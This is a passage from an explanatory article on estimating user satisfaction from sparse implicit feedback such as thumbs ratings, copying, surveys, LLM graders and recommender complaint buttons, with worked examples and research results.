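These figures are upper limits, because Google's actual page may not have contained the answer. For example, a results page could have given the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport into New York, but Google's did not. The researchers checked the real pages and found that Google had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the mobile cases and 56% of the PC cases. In every group, a better page might have answered a further 8% to 15% of abandoned searches. So on American phones, at least about 40% of abandoned searches may have succeeded.

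The researchers were guessing what people wanted, and they give an example of a guess that would have been wrong. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the initials of a university that was playing. He saw its full name in the results and put his phone away. If that query had been in the sample, they would have assumed he wanted the university's website and had failed to reach it.

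The meaning of an abandoned search depends on the request. A person looking for free ringtones has to click on something to get one, so leaving without a click almost certainly means the search failed. A person checking the weather doesn't need to click, because the results page can show the forecast. Most chatbot requests are more like the weather search, because the user can read the whole answer without taking any further action.

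A developer who counts every abandoned search as a failure will also misjudge some improvements. If a search engine starts showing the weather above the results, people get their answer sooner, but abandonment rises because they no longer need to click a result.

### When a teacher says nothing

People who deliberately train a machine also leave many of its actions without comment. Some praise right actions and ignore wrong ones, while others criticize wrong actions and ignore right ones. In user studies, Loftin and colleagues found that people used a variety of such strategies (*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, 2014).

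Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of choosing the right action. With some invented response rates, the same silence leads to opposite conclusions:

| Trainer | Praises right actions | Punishes wrong actions | Chance that an action was right if the trainer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 80% | 10% | 18% |
| Does both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly punishes | 10% | 80% | 82% |

An algorithm that treats praise as +1 and punishment as −1 counts silence as zero for every trainer, so it can't take into account that some trainers use silence to approve and others to disapprove. Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms that consider the trainer's strategy, one of which infers the strategy from the feedback. For example, if a trainer has punished many actions and praised none, the next silence is probably approval. On a task that required choosing the right action for each situation,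 both algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as numbers.

The meaning of a trainer's silence can also change over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy called diminishing returns, in which the trainer gives less and less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. This saves the trainer effort, but a learner that only tries to collect praise could conclude that the action had become worse. Chatbot users may similarly thank an assistant for early good summaries but not for later ones.

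### Supervisors who don't intervene

Spencer and colleagues developed a way for robots to learn from human supervisors who take over the controls when the robot makes a mistake. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), their method changes the robot's behaviour in the whole region around each intervention, which fits people's expectation that a robot won't repeat a mistake they have just corrected.

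When the supervisor leaves the robot alone, that suggests the robot was doing well enough. The evidence is stronger if the supervisor was watching. Suppose 10% of a robot's moves are bad, and an attentive supervisor stops 90% of the bad moves and 2% of the good ones. If the supervisor doesn't stop a move, the chance that it was bad falls from 10% to 1.1%. If the supervisor is watching a fifth of the time, the chance falls only to 8.4%.

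Supervisors in experiments tend to be attentive. In a study for *MILE* (2025), a method that models when and how people intervene, participants first watched three of the robot's attempts so that they could learn what it could do. They then intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, so their decisions not to intervene were informative.

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes an agent trained using people's facial reactions. It acknowledges as a limitation that participants kept their attention on the agent, whereas people outside the study are often busy with their own tasks.

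Even attentive supervisors don't judge every movement, so letting a robot continue is evidence that its behaviour was tolerable, but weaker evidence that it was the best choice. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of operating robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, so they might have left it alone if it had been moving steadily but clumsily. Their own actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

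Silence means approval when a person is watching the system, would recognize a fault in time, and can easily intervene. A programmer who reads each change a coding agent proposes and lets it through meets these conditions. If the agent edits 30 files while the programmer is at lunch, the programmer's silence is not evidence that the edits are good. The agent's developer can partly distinguish these cases by recording whether the programmer opened the changed files, although people sometimes open a file without reading it carefully.

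### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Copying an answer usually suggests that the user liked it, but not copying it doesn't suggest that they disliked it. Copied answers in a log can therefore be treated as positive examples and the rest as unlabelled, since the rest include both successes and failures. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for training on such data.

The naive alternative is to treat every unlabelled example as a failure, as Han and colleagues did with messages that received no heart. A reward model trained this way learns to predict whether users will react rather than whether they are satisfied.

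If satisfied users are equally likely to copy every kind of answer, a developer can use the copy rate to estimate how many answers users liked. Suppose users copy 20% of the answers they like and none that they dislike. If they copy 15% of the answers to one kind of request, they must have liked 75% of them (0.15/0.20). The developer has to learn the 20% figure from another source, but can rank kinds of request by user satisfaction without it, because a higher copy rate means users liked a larger share of the answers.

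In practice, people copy some kinds of answer much more readily than others. Imagine that a chatbot answers equal numbers of coding questions and casual remarks:

| Kind of answer | Users who like it | Satisfied users who copy it | All users who copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Casual conversation | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

Users are happier with conversational answers than with code, but the naive reward model scores code almost nine times as high. Dividing the scores by an average copying rate doesn't correct this. Across both kinds, users copy about 26% of the answers they like, so the division gives 17% satisfaction for conversation and an impossible 153% for code.

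### Estimating preference and action together

ImplicitRM, a method by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tries to estimate how readily users act on each answer as well as how much they like it. The starting point is a formula for what the developer observes:

Y = Y*·T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the user is in a position to act on that preference, for example because they need the text for a document. Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, which happens exactly when Y* and T are both 1. The two hidden values, Y* and T, divide all answers into four groups. The last two columns show how likely an uncopied answer is to belong to each group, based on the invented rates above.

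| Group | Y* | T | Y | Uncopied code | Uncopied conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 89.5% |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7% | 9.9% |

For conversation, the chance that the user liked the answer barely changes when they don't copy it, falling from 90% to 89.5%. For code, it falls from 80% to 66.7%, because satisfied users copy code half the time. ImplicitRM makes this kind of calculation for every answer during training:

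1. One model estimates p, the probability that the user likes the answer, and another estimates t, the probability that the user is active.
2. For an uncopied answer, the method calculates the probability of each remaining group. For example, the probability of "positive and passive" is p(1 − t)/(1 − pt). A copied answer always belongs to "positive and active".
3. Training moves p towards the combined probability of the two positive groups, and t towards that of the two active groups.
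4. The method repeats the calculation with the updated models.

Wang and colleagues proved that this gives an unbiased training objective, meaning that on average it equals the one a developer would use if they knew every user's preference. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities to equal the true ones, which is demanding because a developer who knew the true probabilities would already know how likely users were to be satisfied with each answer.

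Copying data alone can't ensure that the condition holds, because the copying rate depends only on the product of p and t. A rate of 40% could mean that 80% of users like the code and half of those copy it, or that 50% like it and 80% of those copy it. Swapping the two models' estimates for every answer would leave the predicted copying rates unchanged. Thumbs ratings have the same identifiability problem.

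ImplicitRM nevertheless did better than the alternatives in experiments on three public datasets of rated answers. Each rating was converted to liked or disliked, and then the dislikes and some of the likes were hidden to imitate copying. The table shows R², a measure of how well a reward model predicts the hidden ratings. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

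| Dataset | Unlabelled treated as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer assuming that users disliked every unlabelled answer, an assumption several existing methods also avoid. ImplicitRM's lead over the best of those methods was small, and on the first two datasets some other methods had a lower average error. But estimating how readily users act seemed to help, since R² on the safety dataset fell from 0.787 to 0.646 when that part of the method was frozen.

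The correction mattered most when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method was about 0.65 when one in ten liked answers received a reaction, and about 0.10 when nine in ten did. The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, another model judged 92.6% of responses safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% for the naive method and 90.6% for the best competing method.

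These experiments used simulated users. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback ratings, and the chance of a reaction depended on each answer's rating. The simulation left out people's tendency to copy code but not conversation, which is the main reason a method like this is needed. It also excluded accidental copies, which the researchers leave to future work. Testing the method on a real product would require asking some of the users who copied nothing whether they liked the answer.

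## Estimating satisfaction when few users respond

A developer can calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the true satisfaction rate, q, without guessing what silent users think. In the 10,000-conversation example, with 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, q is 0.45% if all 9,905 silent users were dissatisfied and 99.5% if all were satisfied.

### Bounds that assume nothing about silent users

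Economists call this approach partial identification, because the data limit a quantity to a range without fixing its value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such ranges from the law of total probability. For thumbs ratings, it gives:

q = P(response) × P(satisfied, given a response) + P(silence) × P(satisfied, given silence)

The developer knows every term except the last, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is therefore as wide as the share of silent conversations, here about 99 percentage points.

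A range like that is little help with most decisions. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but that Cochran later thought the possible errors it gave were too large to be useful. Adding assumptions can narrow the range, but the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusions, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

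*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For thumbs ratings, the useful assumptions are about k, the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users (r−/r+). For a given k, the share of users who are satisfied, q, equals 45k/(45k + 50).

| Assumption | Lowest q | Highest q |
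|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45% | 99.5% |
| k is at least 1 | 47.4% | 99.5% |
| k is between 1 and 10 | 47.4% | 90% |
| k is between 2 and 5 | 64.3% | 81.8% |

The last row is wrong, although it looks the most useful. In the example, k is 10 and q is 90%, and the developer couldn't detect the error from the thumbs ratings. Even the second row isn't safe for every product, since satisfied buyers on eBay were more likely to leave ratings than mildly dissatisfied ones.

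### Weighting the users who respond

Post-stratification divides conversations into groups, such as topics, and averages the groups' approval rates according to each group's share of use:

estimated q = Σ (n_c / N) × (y_c / m_c)

Here n_c is the number of conversations in group c, m_c is the number with feedback and y_c is the number with a thumbs-up. This averaging gave the correct 90% in the earlier two-topic example.

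Inverse-propensity weighting makes each response stand for several users. The propensity, p, is the probability that a conversation gets feedback, and each thumbs-up counts as 1/p satisfied users:

estimated q = (1/N) × Σ 1/p_i, summed over conversations with a thumbs-up

In the same example, programmers respond 2% of the time, so each of their 84 thumbs-up counts as 50 satisfied users. Other users respond 0.5% of the time, so each of their 24 counts as 200. The total is 84 × 50 + 24 × 200 = 9,000 satisfied users, or 90% again. The two methods always agree if the developer uses each group's response rate as its propensity. Weighting is more flexible, because a statistical model can estimate propensities from many features, such as the topic, language and length of a conversation.

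Both methods fail when satisfied and dissatisfied users in the same group respond at different rates. When 0.5% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users respond in both topics, the programmers' overall response rate is 1.22%, so the developer counts each programmer's thumbs-up as 82 satisfied users. It should count as 200, because only one in 200 satisfied programmers responded. This is why the estimate in that version of the example was only about 53%. Splitting programming into Python and JavaScript wouldn't help if dissatisfied users respond more readily in both.

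Even when response doesn't depend on satisfaction, large weights make the estimate unstable. In the version of the example where weighting gives the right estimate, the non-programmers left only one thumbs-down, and a second would lower the estimate by about two points. If a group never responds, perhaps because its version of the app has no buttons, weighting can't estimate its satisfaction.

Survey designers nonetheless mostly use weights that treat non-response as random, according to *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which calls this assumption implausible for voluntary surveys. Manski thinks such assumptions are rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment.

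### Random ratings in recommender systems

Researchers on recommender systems faced this problem long before chatbots had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In 2006, listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, could rate songs from one to five stars. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the same people had already chosen to give.

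Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. When listeners rated the same song both ways, their ratings mostly agreed, so they hadn't become stricter. Part of the difference arose because LaunchCast tended to play music that suited each listener, but listeners were also selective about what they rated. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Since 65% also said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, the ratings were, by listeners' own account, missing not at random.

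In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied inverse-propensity weighting to incomplete ratings. In one simulation, they started with a complete table of film ratings and revealed 5% of it, mostly high ratings. They tested two sets of predictions. The worse set predicted five stars for many films that people would have given one, and its true average error was 0.10 stars, compared with 0.03 for the better set. Because few one-star ratings were revealed, the errors calculated from the revealed ratings were 0.01 for the worse set and 0.17 for the better one. Weighting recovered the true errors almost exactly, but the researchers had set the propensities (each rating's probability of being revealed) themselves.

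In real data, the propensity may depend on the rating, which is the case that defeats ordinary weighting. Schnabel and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate it:

P(response, given the opinion) = P(opinion, given a response) × P(response) / P(opinion)

The developer can count the first two quantities in the logs. The last one, how common each opinion is among all users, has to come from a random sample. In the thumbs example, suppose a random survey finds that 90% of users are satisfied. Then r+ is 47.4% × 0.95% / 90%, or 0.5%.

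A developer who only wants q can stop at the survey, which already estimates it. The response rates are useful for correcting thumbs data from topics that the survey barely covered, as long as users in those topics respond at similar rates, and for training on the larger, biased dataset. Schnabel and colleagues trained on a version of the LaunchCast data that Marlin and Zemel described in 2009, with over 300,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen themselves. About 2,700 ratings of random songs were enough to estimate the propensities. Training with weights based on those propensities reduced the mean squared error on other random songs from 1.89 to 0.99.

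In a second dataset, 290 people shopped for coats in a mock online store. The researchers estimated propensities from features of the shoppers and coats, without a random sample, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the smaller improvement can't be attributed entirely to the lack of random ratings. Later methods also use a few random ratings to correct their estimates, although *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that such ratings are expensive and scarce.

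### Replacing the random sample with prior knowledge

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to estimate satisfaction with a chatbot without asking a random sample of users. They tested their method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four AI-written answers that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. They used 20,000 answers to 5,000 prompts and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. A clustering program sorted the prompts into 18 topics.

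The researchers then simulated the feedback. For each topic, they drew a response rate between 2% and 12% for satisfied users, and made dissatisfied users between one and ten times as likely to respond. Satisfied users who responded always pressed thumbs-up, and dissatisfied users who responded always pressed thumbs-down. The table compares the estimates, including those from several Bayesian models, which combine data with priors. A prior is a distribution, chosen before the analysis, that describes which values are plausible.

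| Method | Estimated q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted thumbs | 26.2% | |
| Inverse-propensity weighting by topic | 37.9% | |
| Bayesian model, same response rate for satisfied and dissatisfied users in a topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Two response rates, the same in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Two response rates in each topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Two response rates in each topic, informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

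Weighting by topic left a large error because, within each topic, dissatisfied users still responded more often than satisfied ones. Only the last model's interval contained the true value of 62.5%. Its priors put the response rate of satisfied users at about 7% and made dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as likely to respond, while allowing both figures to vary considerably.

Each topic still has two counts and three unknowns, so these priors determine which of the possible combinations are most probable. Morandi and Viswanathan stress that they put no informative prior on quality itself. But once the counts are known, the response rates determine q, so a belief about one implies a belief about the other. With the 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, a ratio of 2.5 implies that 69% of users are satisfied, and a ratio of 10 implies 90%.

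The simulation also favored the priors, because the 7% is exactly the middle of the range from which the researchers drew the response rates. When they removed the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, ordinary weighting was off by 0.2 points and the model with informative priors by 12.5. When dissatisfied users could be up to 30 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, ordinary weighting was off by 31 points and the model by 13. The method therefore greatly improves the estimate if users behave roughly as the priors assume, but can make it worse if they don't.

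For a new product, the researchers suggest setting the priors from the dashboard by assuming that about half of users are satisfied. The developer doubles the thumbs-up rate to estimate r+ and divides thumbs-down by thumbs-up to estimate the ratio. In the 10,000-conversation example, this gives an r+ of 0.9% and a ratio of 1.1. The true ratio of 10 is more than three standard deviations from the centre of the prior for the ratio, so the model's estimate of q would be near the 50% that the developer assumed.

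Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the shortcut is harmless if true satisfaction is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. But the commercial deployment they cite as motivation had a corrected quality of 83%, which is outside that range.

Even under favourable conditions, the estimate was imprecise. The interval in the main test was 34 points wide. Across 50 new simulations, the intervals always contained the true value, but their median width was about 40 points. A developer would learn only that satisfaction was probably somewhere between poor and fairly good.

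The estimate also left out 49% of the answers because the clustering program couldn't assign their prompts to a topic. The researchers dropped these answers because they considered sparse groups too small to support an estimate. But in a real product, people with unusual requests may get the worst answers. Even if a developer knew that 62.5% of the remaining answers satisfied users, the rate for all answers could be anywhere from 32% to 81%.

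A good fit to the thumbs counts doesn't show which model is right. The third model in the table predicted the counts almost as well as the last one, but its error was 26 points, compared with 8 for the last model. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing estimates with a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged. If the developer picks those conversations at random and asks the users to judge them, the answers can replace most of the assumptions.

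### Asking a random sample of silent users

Suppose the developer picks 200 of the silent conversations at random and asks each user whether the answer was satisfactory. 120 users reply, and 108 of them say yes. If all 80 who didn't reply were dissatisfied, 108 of the 200 were satisfied, or 54%. If all 80 were satisfied, the figure is 188 of 200, or 94%. Nearly all conversations are silent, so the range for q is almost the same, and the survey has narrowed it from 99 points to about 40.

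The developer can narrow the range further by following up. Contacting all 80 would be expensive, so the developer picks 40 of them at random and tries harder to reach them, perhaps by email or with a small payment. Suppose 36 reply and 27 of them were satisfied. Depending on the four who still haven't replied, between 27 and 31 of the 40 were satisfied. The 40 are a random half of the 80, so doubling the numbers gives 54 to 62. Adding the original 108 makes 162 to 170 of the 200.

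| Evidence | Lowest satisfaction among silent users | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs alone | 0% | 100% |
| 120 replies from 200 users | 54% | 94% |
| 36 more replies from a follow-up sample of 40 | 81% | 85% |

Of the first 120 users who replied, 90% were satisfied, but this figure is too high because satisfied users answered the survey more readily. A developer who relied on these replies alone would have replaced one selection bias with another. Samples this small also add a random error of six or seven points in either direction. Surveying more people reduces that error, but not the bias from users who don't reply.

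Knowing why people didn't reply can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to an HIV survey in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection rather than refusals. Suppose 30 of the 80 people who didn't reply to the chatbot survey never saw the question because of a random loading error. The developer can exclude them, which leaves 170 people and narrows the first-round range from 54% to 94% down to 64% to 93%.

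The satisfaction question has to reach people who have stopped using the product. If it appears only when they next open the app, the sample will miss anyone who left after a bad answer, even if the developer picked the conversations carefully.

### Paying for reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb tested a paid follow-up on a much larger scale between 2014 and 2016. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) describes the experiment, which covered about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest hadn't left a review eight or nine days after checking out, Airbnb emailed a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the email also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

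The coupon raised the review rate from 24.2% to 37.0% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If it didn't change the ratings of guests who would have reviewed anyway, the additional reviews averaged about 4.28 stars. Nearly half of them gave five stars, and over a third gave four. Most guests who reviewed only because of the coupon were apparently content or mildly disappointed and hadn't thought the stay worth writing about.

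Many bad experiences still went unreviewed. Even with the coupon, 63% of guests left no review, and these guests were more likely than reviewers to have complained to Airbnb's customer service. Fradkin and Holtz could make this comparison because the complaint records included guests who never left a rating. They concluded that the coupon reduced selection bias but didn't remove it.

The invented survey's 60% response rate looks optimistic compared with these rates. If only 74 of 200 users had replied, 67 of them satisfied, the first-round range would have been 34% to 97%, and the follow-up would have mattered even more. A question straight after a conversation might get more replies than an email a week after a trip, but the developer would have to measure that.

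The better ratings didn't help Airbnb much. Each additional review increased a listing's bookings by about 9% over the next 120 days, but the stays were shorter, so nights sold and revenue didn't detectably change. Later guests complained about as often as before. Fradkin and Holtz suggest two reasons. Most listings soon got a review from another guest anyway, and Airbnb showed star ratings only after three reviews, rounded to the nearest half star, so guests couldn't see a slightly more accurate first rating.

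Airbnb needed reviews of hundreds of thousands of listings, whereas a chatbot developer who wants one overall satisfaction figure can pay a few hundred people to respond. At $25 each, 200 replies would cost $5,000. But payment may also lead users to give higher ratings. Fradkin and Holtz cite research suggesting that buyers may return the favour with a better rating when a seller offers a rebate for a review. Airbnb's coupon largely avoided this problem because Airbnb wasn't the host, but a company that pays for ratings of its own chatbot can't avoid it that way.

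### Asking inside the product

Recommender platforms routinely survey random users, and some use the answers in their rankings. ChatGPT also sometimes shows users two answers and asks them to pick the better one, a comparison mode described in *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025). Because OpenAI decides when to ask, the question can reach people who would never have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

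The replies contain less information about satisfaction than a survey would. A user may prefer one of two bad answers, and someone in a hurry may click either to get rid of the question. Cai and Li model careless clicking with this formula:

P(the user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

The share of attentive users who would prefer A is μ, and η measures how attentive a particular user is, from 0 for random clicks to 1 for careful choices. If a user picks A 60% of the time, the user could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ at 60%, or mostly careless (η = 0.2) with μ at 100%. Collecting more clicks can't show which is true. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts judge a few dozen pairs.

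OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, invites users to rate it from one to five stars each time it stops working. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected data this way from over 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users. Only about 5% of sessions were rated, with an average of 4.07 stars. The true average would be about 1.2 if every unrated session would have received one star, and about 4.95 if every one would have received five. Asking only 200 people would leave far less uncertainty if 60% of them responded.

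Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features, including the user's tone and the agent's failures. Users sent more messages in the rated sessions, but the other differences were small. The researchers conclude that silent users probably run into similar problems. However, two users can write similar messages, see similar errors and still feel differently about the result.

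To use the unrated sessions, the researchers trained a model to predict ratings from the 15 features and combined it with the real ratings through prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The number λ controls how much weight the predictions get. Suppose the rated sessions average 4.0 stars, the model predicts an average of 3.8 for those sessions and 3.6 for the unrated ones, and λ is 1. The estimate is 4.0 + (3.6 − 3.8), or 3.8 stars. The model's predictions for the rated sessions are 0.2 stars too low on average, and this error cancels out only if it is the same for the unrated sessions. If silent users are less satisfied than their messages suggest, the estimate is too high.

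The method works better for comparing two versions of a product, because any bias shared by both cancels out. OpenHands assigned each new conversation to a version at random. With ratings alone, the advantage of Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have been from −4% to 12%. Adding the predictions narrowed this range to between 2% and 8%, enough to show that users preferred the newer model.

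Comparing two versions by their ratings is fair only if similar users rate both. Users rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, and the rated GPT-5 sessions had 32% fewer user messages, which Chen and colleagues interpret as people giving up sooner. If many others gave up on GPT-5 without rating it, the true gap could be larger.

### Language models that grade every conversation

A language model can read every transcript and estimate whether the user was satisfied, including in the 99% of conversations without a rating. This method doesn't interrupt users, and the developer can break the results down by topic or week. OpenAI used it in its study of how people use ChatGPT. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains that the grader labelled interactions good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as common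 as bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

A grader that relies on the user's next message can't score the last answer in a conversation, regardless of whether the user left satisfied or gave up. This means the grader has a selection bias too, and the four-to-one ratio covers only answers that users replied to.

Tests against users' own ratings show that graders do better than chance but make many mistakes. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025), people rated their satisfaction with about 2,100 conversations, and a language model then scored the full transcripts. In 70% of pairs with different ratings, the model gave the higher score to the conversation the user had rated higher, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

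A second model in the same study used measures such as how often the assistant repeated itself, how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal and how long the pauses were, rather than the text itself. It was right 68% of the time, and combining the two models raised accuracy to 80%. The text evidently leaves out some of what makes people satisfied or annoyed, such as having to wait.

User satisfaction with coding agents is harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues had three language models score entire OpenHands sessions, and the correlation between the models' scores and users' ratings was only 0.14 to 0.23. The models also rated sessions lower than users did. The small model trained on 15 features reached a correlation of 0.29, which still explains less than a tenth of the variation in users' ratings.

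Other people who read the transcript also struggle to judge the user's satisfaction. When OpenAI's study checked its graders on 149 public conversations, human readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of the interaction (a kappa of 0.13), according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had 350 ratings of which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying. People agreed with the language models in 59% of the ratings and with each other in 47%. But the comparison didn't include the users themselves, so it shows only that the models' judgments resemble those of other outsiders.

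Outside graders lack information that the user has. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) notes that satisfaction depends partly on a person's preferences, expectations and past interactions, and gives its grader a record of the user's earlier ratings. This helps only for users who have rated something before.

Graders also repeat users' mistakes. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to score answers to programmers, and checked the scores partly by looking for thanks or complaints in the next message. But a programmer who hasn't noticed a bug may well say thanks, as the simulated airline customer in Kongsilp's experiment did after the agent failed to cancel their flights.

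A grader that labels this customer satisfied is still right about q. But a developer who combines satisfaction and task success into one score can't tell whether a change in the score came from better answers or happier users.

A random survey can correct a grader's errors about q. The developer has the grader score every conversation, surveyed or not, then applies prediction-powered inference. Because the developer picked the surveyed conversations at random, the grader should make similar errors on them and on the rest, provided that nearly everyone replies. The survey replies keep the estimate at the correct level, and the grader's scores make it more precise.

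A survey of users cannot correct a preference that users share with the automatic judge. Frauen and colleagues mention that human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and their example of a biased automatic judge does too. If users and the judge both rate a long, wrong answer highly, their ratings will agree and the comparison will not reveal the error. To find it, the developer has to check the answer itself, for example by running the code or looking up the booking.

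## Complaint buttons and surveys in recommender systems

Recommender systems use complaints and random surveys to decide what to show people next, so outsiders can check whether a complaint had any effect. For example, after someone rejects a cooking video, a researcher can count how many cooking videos the system recommends afterward.

### How a complaint changes the ranking

A large recommender usually works in two stages. A retrieval model picks hundreds of items from the whole collection, and a ranking model then predicts how the user would respond to each one. The system combines those predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring items first. A simple version is:

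score = P(like) + a × P(share) − b × P(complaint)

The developer chooses the weights a and b. Real systems use more terms. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying and staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

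The weight b sets how many likes one complaint is worth, and complaints are so rare that b has to be large to make any difference. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) puts explicit negative feedback at about 0.3% of interactions. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking video A and a 0.1% chance of complaining about it, while for video B the chances are 33% and 1%. If we ignore shares, B scores higher when b is 1 (0.320 to 0.299), and A scores higher when b is 10 (0.29 to 0.23).

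A complaint can also have a more direct effect on the person who made it. The platform might block the video or channel, add the complaint to the history that its models use as input, or use it as a training example. YouTube doesn't publish the details, so outsiders have had to run experiments to find out what its buttons do.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, published in 2022, reports an experiment with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos, and the sixth did not. In four of those five groups, the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals, such as "Not interested", while in the control group it sent nothing.

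Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 volunteers used a button to reject 30,314 YouTube videos. They were about a third of the volunteers who had the button. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. Research assistants labelled 44,434 of these pairs and counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Estimated share prevented |
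|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The rates come from Tubefilter (2022), which describes them as shares of participants, although Mozilla measured shares of video pairs. The last column comes from Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*.

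These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the assistants mostly labelled pairs that a model had picked to cover a wide range of similarity. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates a rate of about 2.3% across all pairs in the control group. If the 43% reduction also holds across all pairs, the most effective button cuts similar videos from about 23 to 13 in every 1,000 recommendations.

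YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because this could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. A spokesperson said the buttons apply to a particular video or channel, as reported in TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

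That defence is reasonable for "Not interested", because someone who rejects one gruesome war video may still want news about the war. Mozilla concedes that one press of the button may not justify suppressing a whole topic. The defence is weaker for "Don't recommend channel", which is a clear instruction. Recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% to 0.1% but did not stop. A few volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case.

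The extension's button took one click, while YouTube's own controls took at least two. Volunteers who had the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who didn't. A few very active people made that difference statistically uncertain, but among volunteers who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was clear. A more convenient button alone can therefore double the number of complaints.

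### What repeated complaints achieve

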